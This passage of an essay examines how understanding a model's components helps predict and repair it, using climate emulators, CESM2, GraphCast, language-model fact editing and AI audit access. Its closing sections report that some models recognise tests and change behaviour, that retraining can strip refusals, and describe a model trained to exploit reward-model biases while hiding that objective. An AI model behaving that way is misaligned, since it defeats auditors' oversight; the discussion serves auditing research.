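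One of his examples is detailed enough to test the argument. In *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*, Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019) trained networks to imitate small cloud models embedded in a simulation of an ocean-covered planet. Each network took 304 numbers describing a column of air and predicted 218 numbers describing how clouds heat and moisten the column, how much rain falls and how radiation passes through. The correct outputs obey four conservation laws, for energy, water, infrared radiation and sunlight.

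The networks had the same number of layers and nodes but treated the laws differently. The unconstrained network learned only to minimise its prediction error. The penalised networks also lost marks for breaking the laws:

loss = α × violation + (1 − α) × error

Here the violation is the mean squared imbalance in the four budgets, and α sets how much it counts. The last network had the laws built in. It predicted 214 of the outputs freely, and four fixed layers then calculated the other four from the laws.

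The team tested all of them in a baseline climate like that in the training data and in one with a surface 4 °C warmer everywhere, which took the tropics outside the training range. Errors and violations are averages in W²/m⁴, and lower is better.

| Model | Error, baseline | Violation, baseline | Error, 4 °C warmer | Violation, 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 295 | 28 | 747 | 265 |
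| Unconstrained network | 156 | 458 | 633 | 300,000 |
| Penalised, α = 0.01 | 154 | 125 | 471 | 2,000 |
| Penalised, α = 0.5 | 177 | 5.0 | 496 | 470 |
| Laws built in | 169 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 567 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The lightly penalised network was the most accurate in both climates. In the warmer climate, its error was 26% lower than the unconstrained network's, while building the laws into the network reduced the error by only 10%.

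O'Loughlin and colleagues say that the unconstrained network performed best in the baseline climate, but these figures don't quite show that. It did perform best in a follow-up that used a full year of training data instead of three months. For that follow-up, *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) reports errors of 149 for the unconstrained network, 151 for the lightly penalised one and 152 for the one with the laws built in. Retraining the networks could easily change gaps this small.

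The violations differ far more. The square root of 458 is about 21, so the unconstrained network's budgets were typically out of balance by about 21 watts per square metre, even in the familiar climate. Extra carbon dioxide changes the planet's energy budget by on the order of 1 watt per square metre. Local imbalances may partly cancel over the globe, but nothing in the unconstrained network ensures that they do.

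*Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018) describes an unconstrained network that conserved energy "to a remarkable degree". But conserving energy well in one climate is weak evidence that a network will do so in another. The heavily penalised network almost balanced its budgets in the baseline climate, with a violation of 5, but warming raised the violation to 470. The network with built-in conservation laws stayed within rounding error in both climates.

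### What the built-in layers let someone predict

The layers' arithmetic explains why warming made no difference. In simplified form, the water in a column of air can change only through evaporation from below and rain falling out. The column has 30 levels. The network predicts the change in water at 29 of them, and a fixed layer calculates the last:

change at last level = evaporation − rain − (sum of changes at the other 29)

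Suppose evaporation adds 5 units, rain removes 3, and the network predicts that the other 29 levels gain 1.6 in total. The layer then sets the last change to 0.4, and the column gains exactly 2. If the network wrongly predicts a gain of 9 for those 29 levels, the layer sets the last change to −7 and the total is still 2.

Anyone who knows about this layer can therefore say that the network would conserve water in a climate 10 °C warmer, without running it or having data from such a climate. Someone who knows only the penalised network's test results would have to run that network to find out whether it would. The same is true for any other climate, so knowing about a component clearly lets someone answer more what-if questions here.

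The arithmetic also suggests where errors should collect. If the predicted rain is 1 unit too high and everything else is right, the last level comes out 1 unit too dry. *Enforcing Analytic Constraints* describes five networks that calculated the leftover changes in humidity and temperature at different heights. Each performed worse at the heights where it calculated these leftovers. The team tried to reduce these errors by giving the calculated outputs more weight in the loss function. The result also supports O'Loughlin's argument, because someone who understood the layer could have predicted that moving the calculation would move the error.

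O'Loughlin and colleagues compare the penalised network to a climate simulation whose errors are corrected afterwards, and the network with built-in laws to a simulation that represents the physics well from the start. The first comparison doesn't fit, because the penalty acts during training. Beucler and colleagues did test a correction made after training. They trained networks without the four calculated outputs, then worked these out from the laws. These networks also conserved everything to within rounding error, and their overall error was within 3% of that of the networks with built-in layers.

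The calculated outputs were mostly less accurate when the calculation was added after training. In one pair of networks, the error in moistening at the calculated level was 240 when the calculation was added afterward and 44 when the layer was present during training. The final step that enforces the laws therefore provides the guarantee, and training with that step in place mainly improves the outputs it calculates.

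A network can conserve water and still put it in the wrong place. *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2020) tested networks in the tropics of the warmer climate, where the inputs were least familiar. Networks with no constraints, with penalties for breaking the conservation laws, and with the laws built in all failed there, making errors such as overestimating by a factor of five how much clouds moisten the air. Constraints do reduce the error in a new climate, as the 2019 results had suggested, but even with the laws built in, the error more than tripled after warming.

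The tropical predictions improved when the researchers replaced specific humidity with relative humidity as an input. Specific humidity is the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air, which can rise steeply as air warms and so leave the training range. Relative humidity is the fraction of the possible vapour that the air holds, so it stays mostly between 0 and 1 in any climate. A network that used relative humidity was much more accurate in the warmer tropics, though it still made errors because clouds reach higher in a warmer climate.

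*Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* extends this approach to other inputs, for example by replacing temperature with a measure of a rising air parcel's buoyancy. With these changes, networks stayed accurate across a wide range of climates in three atmospheric models, and *CERA* (2025) compares a newer method against this one. The reason for expecting the conversion to relative humidity to work concerns the inputs and the physics of water vapour, and doesn't require knowing what happens in the network's layers, though a defender of O'Loughlin could call the conversion itself a component with a known function.

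The 4 °C experiment therefore supports a narrower version of O'Loughlin's claim. Someone who knows about the conservation layers can answer questions about budgets in any climate, but needs statistical understanding to say how much more rain the network would predict if humidity rose by 5%, so someone with both kinds of knowledge can answer more questions.

These layers are also an unusually easy case, because people designed them for one purpose and no later layer could undo their effect. A part in the middle of a network, or a cloud scheme in a climate model with fuzzy modularity, interacts with everything downstream, so we can infer less about the output from knowing its function. The experiments also don't show how a network would behave inside a running climate model. O'Loughlin's abstract cites this work as an example of tracing instability to unconstrained layers, but Beucler and colleagues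 scored the networks on recorded simulation data, which measures their errors, not their stability.

### Understanding the model and understanding the climate

The question "What would happen to the rain if the sea were 4 °C warmer?" can be about what a network would predict or about what would happen on Earth. Running the network with a warmer sea as input answers the first question but may provide little evidence about the second. Philosophers who disagree about whether opaque models provide understanding sometimes have different questions in mind.

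In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that the main limit on how well a model helps us understand the world is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent, rather than the model's complexity or opacity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. One of her examples is a network that identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its calculations. Another network guessed people's sexual orientation from pictures of their faces. Its accuracy explains very little without independent evidence of how faces and sexual orientation are related. Sullivan does not claim that people can learn from a model they know nothing about, but she thinks a high-level grasp of it is enough.

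The link matters for the cloud networks because they learned from a simulated planet with no land and with simplified clouds. Someone who understood every component of these networks would still not know from that alone how clouds on Earth respond to warming. But knowledge of a component can be part of the evidence that Sullivan asks for. For example, if a network provably conserves energy, as the real atmosphere does, that is one more similarity between them.

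Jebeile and colleagues argue that people need to understand machine-learning models better than they now do in order to understand the world through them. If a small change to the input produces a large change in the output, scientists need to know whether the climate is that sensitive or only the model is. A similar problem arose in the official Swiss climate scenarios, which used a more traditional statistical correction to match simulated temperatures to local records. The correction tended to amplify temperature changes high in the Alps and dampen them in the valleys, and the scenarios' own report found no straightforward physical explanation for this. A user who asked how much a mountain village would warm might therefore get an answer that was partly an artefact of the correction.

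This is a real disagreement with Sullivan, since both sides are discussing what people can learn about the world. But testing how a model reacts to small input changes requires only black-box access. The objection shows that scientists need statistical understanding of their models, but showing that they need to know the components would take a further argument.

In *Understanding climate phenomena with data-driven models* (2020), Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger also ask when a model helps people understand the climate. They judge a model by how accurately and how deeply it represents the phenomenon, and by how well a person can grasp it. Using a case from atmospheric research, they argue that data-driven models can provide understanding, even though such models can at first seem either unnecessary or inadequate by these standards. To gain understanding from such a model, scientists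 must be able to argue from its agreement with background knowledge that it represents the phenomenon accurately, and they must be able to simplify it enough to grasp it. Part of grasping it is manipulating it until they can roughly anticipate what it will do.

Jebeile and colleagues describe their aims as different from these but complementary. They are less hopeful about manipulating large networks, which have too many inputs and weights to explore systematically, and they doubt that a few trials would achieve much. Knüsel and Baumberger's condition that scientists must be able to simplify the model partly addresses this worry, but it also excludes many of the networks that people most want to use.

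O'Loughlin and colleagues say their analysis is in the same spirit as Knüsel and Baumberger's, but add that "not all manipulations are equal", since changing inputs provides only statistical understanding. The two positions are compatible because Knüsel and Baumberger want to know whether a model can teach people about clouds, for which changing its inputs may be enough, whereas O'Loughlin and colleagues want to know why the model itself behaves as it does.

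Sam Baron's *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (2023) also discusses the model rather than the world. Baron compares counterfactual explanations with the theory of causes that Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. He concludes that these explanations can provide causal understanding of an AI system, but only within limits. O'Loughlin and colleagues cite him to support a more negative point, that a plausible explanation of this general kind may have nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction.

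By Woodward's standard, Baron seems right that changing an input can reveal a cause. If raising a loan applicant's income and nothing else turns a refusal into an approval, then income affects the model's decision. O'Loughlin and colleagues allow that input tests might establish such causes, but object that the steps between input and decision remain unknown. The applicant can use the answer without knowing those steps, but a bank would need to know them to work out what would happen if it replaced part of the model.

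## Finding and repairing an error

Repairing a model means noticing that an output is wrong, finding the part responsible, and changing it without damaging the rest. Scientists have taken the climate model CESM2 through these steps, and they still disagree about how much of the repair was right.

### A model that made the ice age too cold

The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) released the Community Earth System Model version 2 (CESM2) in 2018. The model reproduced the amount of global warming since 1850, about 1.1 °C, but it warmed too little over land for much of the twentieth century, according to NCAR's slides about the model's successor (NCAR, 2025).

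CESM2 also had a high equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Its sensitivity was between 5.3 and 6.1 °C, depending on the resolution and the method of calculation, compared with 2 to 4 °C in earlier versions. Duffy, Simpson and colleagues point out that it was also higher than in many other models of the same generation and higher than estimates from other evidence. This was suspicious but didn't prove that anything was wrong. The new version simulated some clouds more realistically, which could have made its sensitivity both higher and more accurate.

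The Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest part of the last ice age about 21,000 years ago, provided a harder test. The air contained much less carbon dioxide, and ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe. Traces in ancient sediments suggest that the world was about 5.6 °C colder than before industrialisation, with a 95% range of 4.4 to 6.8 °C. When researchers ran CESM2 under ice-age conditions in 2021, the simulated world cooled by more than 11 °C.

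The problem may not have shown up in simulations of the twentieth century because two errors cancelled out. People emitted greenhouse gases, which warm the planet, and aerosols, small particles that cool it, partly by making clouds more reflective. Suppose greenhouse gases caused 1.6 °C of warming and aerosols caused 0.5 °C of cooling. A model that produced 2.2 °C of warming and 1.1 °C of cooling would get the same net warming of 1.1 °C. The ice-age simulations kept aerosol emissions at their preindustrial level, so an exaggerated response to aerosols could not offset an exaggerated response to everything else.

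Testing the model on ice-age inputs revealed an error that had not appeared with familiar inputs. To find the cause, the researchers had to change parts of the model.

### Swapping the cloud schemes

In *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2*, Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2022) replaced the new cloud schemes one at a time with their predecessors. The ice nucleation scheme determines how ice crystals form in clouds. The microphysics scheme calculates how droplets and crystals grow, melt and fall, and the turbulence scheme handles mixing and shallow clouds in the lower atmosphere.

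They ran each version for 100 years under preindustrial conditions and 100 years under ice-age conditions, using a coarser grid than the standard model's to save computing time. They did not retune the model after a swap in these runs, so any difference came from the swap. They calculated climate sensitivity from separate runs with a simplified ocean.

| Cloud schemes | Ice-age temperature change (°C) | Cooling removed (°C) | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
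|---|---|---|---|
| All new | −9.0 | – | 6.1 |
| Old ice nucleation, others new | −5.9 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Old microphysics, others new | −6.3 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Old turbulence, others new | −8.9 | 0.1 | 6.2 |
| All old | −6.3 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The turbulence scheme made almost no difference. The three separate effects add up to 5.9 °C, more than twice the 2.7 °C that the old schemes removed together. This resembles the earlier example in which a model multiplies two components, so that removing either one removes the whole output. The excess cooling seems to require both the new ice nucleation and the new microphysics, so it would be a mistake to attribute 3.1 °C of it to ice nucleation and another 2.7 °C to microphysics.

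A run with the old versions of both those schemes and the new turbulence scheme would have tested this directly, but the study doesn't include one. The version with all the old schemes used the whole previous atmosphere model, which also differed in other ways, such as its treatment of aerosols. The temperatures are also provisional, because after 100 years the version with all the new schemes was still losing about 1 watt per square metre and would have cooled further.

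The researchers could have corrected the simulated ice age by going back to an old scheme. They kept the new schemes because these had a stronger basis in theory and had improved the balance between liquid and ice in clouds over the Southern Ocean. Instead, they looked for a fault inside the microphysics.

### An outdated limit on ice crystals

Jonah Shaw and colleagues had already found a suspicious piece of code while studying Arctic clouds. It limited the number of ice crystals that a cloud could contain. Gettelman, Morrison and colleagues (2023), in *Importance of ice nucleation and precipitation on climate*, give the formula for the limit:

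*N*max = *N*het + *N*hom + *N*Mey

The first two terms give the number of crystals that form by two routes in cirrus, thin clouds high in the atmosphere. The third came from an older formula for mixed-phase clouds, which contain both ice and liquid water below 0 °C. When CESM2's developers replaced that formula with the new ice nucleation scheme, they set the third term to zero but did not add the new scheme's crystals to the sum.

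Suppose the old formula supplied 10 crystals per litre in a mixed-phase cloud and the cirrus terms supplied none. The limit was then 10, so all the crystals could form. If the new scheme also supplies 10, the limit is now zero, so the model blocks the crystals the scheme was meant to add.

The mass of ice could still increase, so it collected in fewer and larger crystals, which fell out of the cloud faster. This loss of ice can affect climate sensitivity because liquid droplets replace some cloud ice as the air warms. Droplets reflect more sunlight, which counteracts part of the warming. This effect is weaker in a cloud that starts with too little ice. The same process works in reverse when the climate cools, so a shortage of ice could also make a simulated ice age too cold.

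The formula helps explain the results of the swaps. Returning to the old ice nucleation scheme presumably restored the term included in the limit, which would have let the crystals form again. The fault was in the connection between two schemes, so testing each scheme alone might not have revealed it. The swaps narrowed the search, but someone still had to read the code to find the missing term.

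The limit had prevented excessive ice formation in an earlier version of the microphysics, which used the old nucleation scheme and 30-minute time steps. It is therefore a good example of the kludges that Lenhard and Winsberg warned about.

Removing the limit reduced the ice-age cooling from 9.0 to 6.9 °C and barely changed the preindustrial temperature. But it also raised the concentration of ice crystals about 7 km above the northern middle latitudes to more than 900 per litre, roughly ten times what aircraft and other instruments have measured. Zhu and colleagues suspected that the time step was too long. The microphysics code calculated changes in steps of 600 seconds, and a process that runs at a fixed rate for that long can overshoot.

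They tried shorter time steps. At 300 seconds the crystal count in that region fell to about 300 per litre, and at 150 seconds to about 100. Shortening the step below 75 seconds made little difference to the crystals or to the clouds' effect on warming, so they chose 75.

| Change to the new schemes | Ice-age temperature change (°C) | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −9.0 | 6.1 |
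| Limit removed | −6.9 | 5.0 |
| Shorter time step | −8.2 | 4.8 |
| Both | −6.4 | 4.0 |

These two effects come much closer to adding up than those of the scheme swaps did. Separately, the changes removed 2.1 and 0.8 °C of cooling, a total of 2.9 °C, and together they removed 2.6 °C. The shorter time step reduced the cooling even with the limit in place, so it must also have affected something other than the blocked crystals. The researchers mention rain processes as a possible explanation but did not determine the cause.

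The team then made minor adjustments, added a much looser limit on ice crystals, and ran the repaired model for 500 years. It cooled by 6.7 °C, and an extrapolation suggested the cooling would eventually reach 7.3 °C, slightly more than the evidence allows. It also reproduced the warming since 1850 about as well as the original, so two models with very different sensitivities could match the same record. The cooling effect of aerosols on clouds had weakened from 1.7 to 1.3 watts per square metre, which supports the idea that errors had cancelled out.

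According to NCAR's *The Paleoclimate-Calibrated CESM2 and simulations*, the effect on global temperature takes more than 50 years to emerge. In high-emission scenarios, the repaired model projects about 10% less warming by 2100. Its drawbacks include about 20% more computing and larger errors in sea surface temperature, though NCAR expects more tuning could reduce those errors. The repaired model can also still warm without stopping in very hot climates. Under conditions like those of about 50 million years ago, this happens at six times the preindustrial carbon dioxide level, compared with four times in the original model.

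### Was the limit really to blame?

O'Loughlin and colleagues use CESM2 as an example of modellers tracing a bias to a component. They say that returning to the original microphysics made the model behave as expected, which led the modellers to find and correct wrong particle concentrations. This fairly summarizes the 2022 experiments, but later work makes the diagnosis less certain.

Gettelman and colleagues removed the same limit while developing PUMAS, the next version of the microphysics. They also got far too many ice crystals, but they blamed the new nucleation scheme, which let too many dust particles form ice. They let only 5% of the dust form ice and changed how the model counted the particles. The resulting version also included other changes to the microphysics, and its clouds responded to warming about the same as before.

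They suggest that excessive ice formation influenced the ice-age repair and may have made that repair so sensitive to the time step. If so, removing the limit lowered the climate sensitivity partly by introducing another error. Several scientists, including Jiang Zhu and Andrew Gettelman, worked on both papers. The new tests used the atmosphere alone with warmer seas and did not simulate the ice age, so they do not show how PUMAS would have performed in an ice-age simulation.

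McGraw, Storelvmo and colleagues (2023) raise a second challenge in *On the links between ice nucleation, cloud phase, and climate sensitivity*. They adjusted CESM2 so that its global balance of cloud ice and liquid matched satellite observations, then tested several ways of representing ice nucleation. Clouds amplified warming strongly in every version, including one with no ice nucleation, much as they did in the original model. McGraw and colleagues conclude that the update from CESM1 to CESM2 made the clouds more realistic, even though it weakened ice formation partly by mistake, and that CESM2's high sensitivity reflects this improvement.

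The outdated formula was a mistake regardless of its effect on the climate. The ice-age evidence against the original model also remains valid, because a model with realistic present-day clouds can still respond unrealistically to a large change. It is still uncertain whether the limit was the main cause of the excessive cooling or whether removing it compensated for an error elsewhere. Simulating the ice age with the limit removed, the dust corrected and nothing else changed would help distinguish these possibilities.

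The developers have kept the change. In a February 2026 talk, *The path towards CESM3 and status of coupled simulations*, Hannay reported a lower climate sensitivity in CESM3 than in CESM2 and attributed it to removing the limit along with other improvements in PUMAS. Simulated aerosols now cool the planet by 0.7 watts per square metre instead of 1.6, closer to an independent estimate of about 1.0. But the slides do not separate the effect of removing the limit from the effects of the other improvements, and every component model in CESM3 has changed significantly, so this is weaker evidence about the cause than the swaps in CESM2. It is also hard to reconcile with the small effect that Gettelman and colleagues found.

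Hannay also describes a fault that was harder to test for. In about 30% of the development runs, the Labrador Sea between Canada and Greenland froze over and usually stayed frozen. This could happen after 20, 100 or even 200 simulated years, so the developers could not rule out a later freeze in the other runs.

One cause was a scheme for how small ocean eddies restore the layering of the water after deep mixing. The scheme acts more strongly where the mixing reaches deeper, as in the Labrador Sea, where it trapped warm water below a cold surface and ice grew. The developers turned the scheme off there. They also added a scheme in which waves break up the ice, the smaller pieces melt faster, and the open water allows more waves. Turning off the eddy scheme in one sea has a clear physical reason, but like the old limit on ice crystals, it is a special rule that future developers will have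 to remember.

### Replacing a transform that assumed a flat map

FourCastNet's developers suspected that its forecasts became unstable because the Fourier transform treats the globe as a flat sheet. The network multiplies the transform's waves by learned weights, so it processes a pattern the same way wherever it lies on the sheet. But on a latitude-longitude map, a storm 1,000 km wide covers about 9° of longitude at the equator and about 52° at 80° north, so the network has to treat the same storm as two different shapes.

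Bonev and colleagues cured the instability by switching to spherical harmonics, waves that, as O'Loughlin and colleagues explain, pass smoothly over the poles.

The repair required training a new network, so comparing it with the original is harder than comparing versions of CESM2 with different cloud schemes. To better isolate the transform's effect, researchers could train several networks of each design from different random starting points and check whether instability depends on the design. They could also check whether errors first grow near the poles.

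### Turning up a feature to strengthen weak storms

Retraining a large network is expensive, so it would be useful to repair one by adjusting a few internal values while it runs. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) tried this with GraphCast, which underestimates how much rapidly intensifying hurricanes strengthen. They selected two features from MacMillan and Ouellette's sparse autoencoder, one associated with convection (the rising of warm, moist air) and the other with vorticity (the spin of the air) near the surface.

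They adjusted each feature with the rule

*f*′ = *f* + (α − 1) × max(*f* − *f*normal, 0)

where *f* is the feature's activation and *f*normal is its usual value at the same place and time of year without a storm. If the activation is 5 and the normal value is 2, setting α to 2 raises it to 8, and setting α to 0 lowers it to 2. The researchers applied the rule at every six-hour step within 1,500 km of the storm's starting position.

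Returning the features to normal weakened seven forecast storms, reducing the fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the vorticity feature. Doing the same to control features that were active about as often across the globe reduced it by less than 0.1 hPa. But inside the storms, the controls were only about 2% as active as the group of convection features they were matched to, so there was little to change. Features equally active inside the storms would have been a fairer comparison.

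The researchers then turned the features up and measured the error in each storm's lowest pressure. At the best setting for each storm, the convection feature reduced the error by a median of 51% and the vorticity feature by 42%. These figures overstate how well a usable repair would work, because a forecaster can't choose the best setting before knowing what the storm will do. The settings also included one that left the forecast unchanged, so the best setting could never do worse than the original forecast.

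Gu and Last therefore also chose the setting for each storm from the other six. They compared the results with an ordinary statistical correction, which adds the other six storms' average pressure error at the same stage of the forecast. The table gives the pressure errors in hPa.

| Storm | Unmodified | Convection feature | Vorticity feature | Statistical correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 3.96 |
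| Michael | 6.40 | 5.72 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 12.88 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Goni | 4.71 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 7.54 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.50 | 3.81 | 2.28 |
| Wilma | 11.37 | 9.69 | 6.74 | 7.25 |
| Median | 6.40 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.28 |

With these settings, the convection feature still improved five of the seven forecasts, but it made Haishen and Haiyan much too strong, and the median error rose. The vorticity feature improved all seven. The statistical correction had a slightly lower median error and gave the best result for four storms, and it needed no access to the network's internals.

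Correcting the pressure afterwards leaves the forecast winds and rain unchanged, whereas editing a feature changes the whole storm. This is an advantage if the other changes are also improvements, but the study scored only the pressure. All seven storms intensified rapidly, so the results also do not show whether the vorticity edit would exaggerate storms that stay weak. The same doubt applies to the statistical correction, which the researchers fitted to the same kind of storm.

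The scores also depend on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a model. GraphCast learned from ERA5, whose grid is too coarse to capture the centre of a hurricane. For these seven storms, ERA5's lowest pressures are more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements, so a forecast can match ERA5 well and still greatly underestimate a storm's strength.

Gu and Last write that amplification "locates the intensity error" in specific features. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because strengthening a feature that deepens storms can offset a forecast error that arises elsewhere. Their further evidence comes from a forecast of Hurricane Ida, in which doubling groups of related features increased the activity of GraphCast's cyclone feature by up to 65%. Feeding the model the ERA5 weather at every step increased it by 85%. The edits therefore moved the cyclone feature's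 activity in the right direction, but this does not identify where the forecast first went wrong.

Another of their experiments shows that removing a part that seems meaningless can make forecasts worse. Some of GraphCast's features stay attached to the same points of its internal grid even when the researchers rotate all the weather around the globe. When they switched off one such feature, which matched no physical quantity, the two-day forecast error for the height of a pressure surface about 5.5 km up rose by 1.5 m, or 19%. Switching off a feature with similar coverage changed almost nothing. Many of the other grid-locked features had smaller effects, so this one is not typical.

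### Editing a fact in a language model

Researchers have tested whether locating a fact in a language model helps them change it. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues disturbed a model's internal values for the subject of a sentence, such as the Eiffel Tower, so that the model no longer produced the right city. They then restored the values one at a time to see which brought the answer back. The results pointed to layers around the middle of the network, and the team edited weights there to replace the old fact with a new one.

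Peter Hase and colleagues checked this reasoning in 2023. They edited facts at various layers and compared the success of each edit with the strength of the tracing result at that layer. When they replaced one fact with another, the tracing results did not help in choosing which layer to edit. Edits could work well in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. In one variant of the task, the tracing results were related to success, but the choice of layer alone predicted success much better.

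The tracing results may still be correct. Tracing identifies a place where restoring a value brings back the existing answer, while an edit needs a place from which it can override that answer. A publisher can correct a misprint in the author's file or on the printing plate, so fixing it on the plate does not show that the mistake began there. In 2025, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch found a case in which the best possible edits to randomly chosen attention heads worked as well as adjusting the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited part was the original source of the behaviour.

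Phillip Guo and colleagues gave a more hopeful answer in 2025. They distinguished components that look up a fact from those that only help to preserve an output. Compared with the other methods they tested, including unrestricted retraining, retraining only the lookup components produced edits that held up better when the format of the question changed. It also made the old information harder to bring back through further training and had fewer side effects.

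These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, because the two sets of findings concern different ways of locating a fact, and these use a stricter standard of success. Someone who changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome should test several wordings of the question and check that the model still places the Louvre in Paris. If the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, they should also check whether a little retraining brings it back. An edit that works only for the original question may have changed one route to the answer and left the others intact. Editing a component and retraining the model can also overlap, since Guo and colleagues made their edits through training and used knowledge of the components to decide where to apply it.

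### Comparing models that differ in one part

The swaps in CESM2 identified the cause of the error because each version differed from the original in one known way. Climate modellers also compare models from different groups through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which runs them under common conditions. Scientists sometimes attribute agreement among many of these models to the equations they share. The cause of a disagreement is harder to find because the models usually differ in many ways at once, as they did in the earlier Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP).

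Modellers have responded by narrowing the comparison. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe CMIP projects that focus on particular processes, such as cloud feedbacks or snow and soil moisture. They also cite the climate scientist Isaac Held, who argued in 2005 for building hierarchies of models, from simple to comprehensive, so that scientists can see what changes when they add or remove one source of complexity.

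Improving a single scheme can have wide effects. For example, in 2002 William Collins and colleagues updated how an American atmosphere model calculates the way water vapour absorbs and emits heat, and the model's simulated climate improved substantially. Around the same time, other researchers improved the schemes for low clouds over the ocean by representing the sharp jump in temperature and humidity above the clouds more accurately and by including the way cooling at the cloud tops stirs the air below.

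In 2001, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could not say whether clouds would amplify or reduce warming. By 2021, it had high confidence that they would amplify warming. O'Loughlin and colleagues attribute this change partly to better cloud schemes. This is plausible, but many other things changed over those twenty years, so the history is weaker evidence for any one scheme than a controlled test that replaced only that scheme.

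AIMIP Phase 1, the comparison by Henn and colleagues that revealed disagreements about warmer seas, is now something close to an AMIP for AI climate models. But the models differ in both design and weights, so the comparison alone cannot show which part causes a disagreement.

Controlled comparisons exist on a smaller scale, such as those between networks trained with and without conservation constraints. A shared project could extend these by asking each group to submit pairs of models that differ in one layer, one constraint or one part of the training data. Each group would need to train several copies of both versions, because a difference between two single models might come from random variation between training runs rather than from the change itself.

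## Deciding whether access to a model's internals is worth having

The scientists who repaired CESM2 could read its code and swap its parts. An outside auditor of an AI model usually has to ask the developer for that kind of access. Developers have reason to refuse because the weights are valuable and a leak can't be undone. Whether an auditor should insist depends on how much more people learn when they can examine a model's internals.

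### What each level of access permits

Auditors often describe access as black-box, which allows only queries, white-box, which opens the whole model, or grey-box, which is anything in between. "Grey-box" is too loose to be much use, and naming what the investigator receives is clearer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to a partial view of the internals, such as the probability of each possible next word. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) applies it to the records of a system in use.

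| What the investigator receives | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Queries: the output for any chosen input | Performance tests, perturbation tests and hand-written attacks |
| Probabilities of the possible next words | Seeing how close the model came to another answer, and using this to guide a search for failures |
| Logs: past prompts, retrieved documents and actions | Reconstructing a particular incident |
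| Weights and activations | Gradients, ablation, patching and further training |
| Development records: training data, documentation, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to its source and choosing what to test |

A later row does not include the earlier ones. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted document that the assistant looks up, or an instruction hidden in a message. The firm can check the documents and messages in its logs, but only the model's provider can check the training data. A regulator who sees only outputs may have to build an imitation of the model and study that, which supports much weaker conclusions. If the corrupted document was the cause, the firm could find it using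 the logs, but someone with only the weights could not.

Query access also varies in which version of the model evaluators can query and for how long. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a developer can let evaluators query a version that doesn't refuse requests, with the safety filters off. This lets evaluators see capabilities that the filters might otherwise hide. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

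The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, in which deeper access to the model comes with more information about it. This could simplify negotiations, but if an audit at the highest level succeeds, nobody can tell whether access to the weights or the extra information led to the success.

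### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues argue that a large model has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying fault. An auditor who sees only the final output can't study the model separately from any filters around it. Finding a failure from outputs alone also gives little guidance on how to fix it.

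An auditor who has the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can also train the model further to find out what dangerous knowledge it withholds. Developers train models to withhold such knowledge, but a little more training on harmful examples can remove most of that restraint.

The advantage of gradients is less clear for language models than for image classifiers, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount as they can a pixel. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some query-based attacks are competitive and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. Several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradient searches on openly released models, so gradients are useful, but an auditor with only query access to GPT-4 could have run the same searches.

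The argument about proving absence is more ambitious. Suppose an auditor worries that a model echoes its users' politics. Querying the model can show only that it didn't do so in the cases tried. The auditor would have stronger evidence that it doesn't if no classifier could predict from the model's internal values whether a user was conservative or liberal. But the auditor can try only some classifiers, and a simple one can miss information that is present.

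*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query-based testing as the minimum for an informative audit. Such testing applies to any kind of model, is easy to repeat, and measures how the system itself behaves, which is what matters to a user who gets bad advice. It also takes little computation. By contrast, Barez and colleagues report that training the substitute network for one circuit-tracing method can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters, and leading models are far larger.

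The defence depends on a model behaving the same way under test as in use. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour, so a good score may not show how they behave in use. Auditors can reduce this problem by making tests resemble real use, but they can't be sure they have removed it.

### A hidden objective and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues set up an auditing game in 2025. One group trained a language model to exploit known biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then tried to find it by testing the model's behaviour, examining its internals and analysing its training data.

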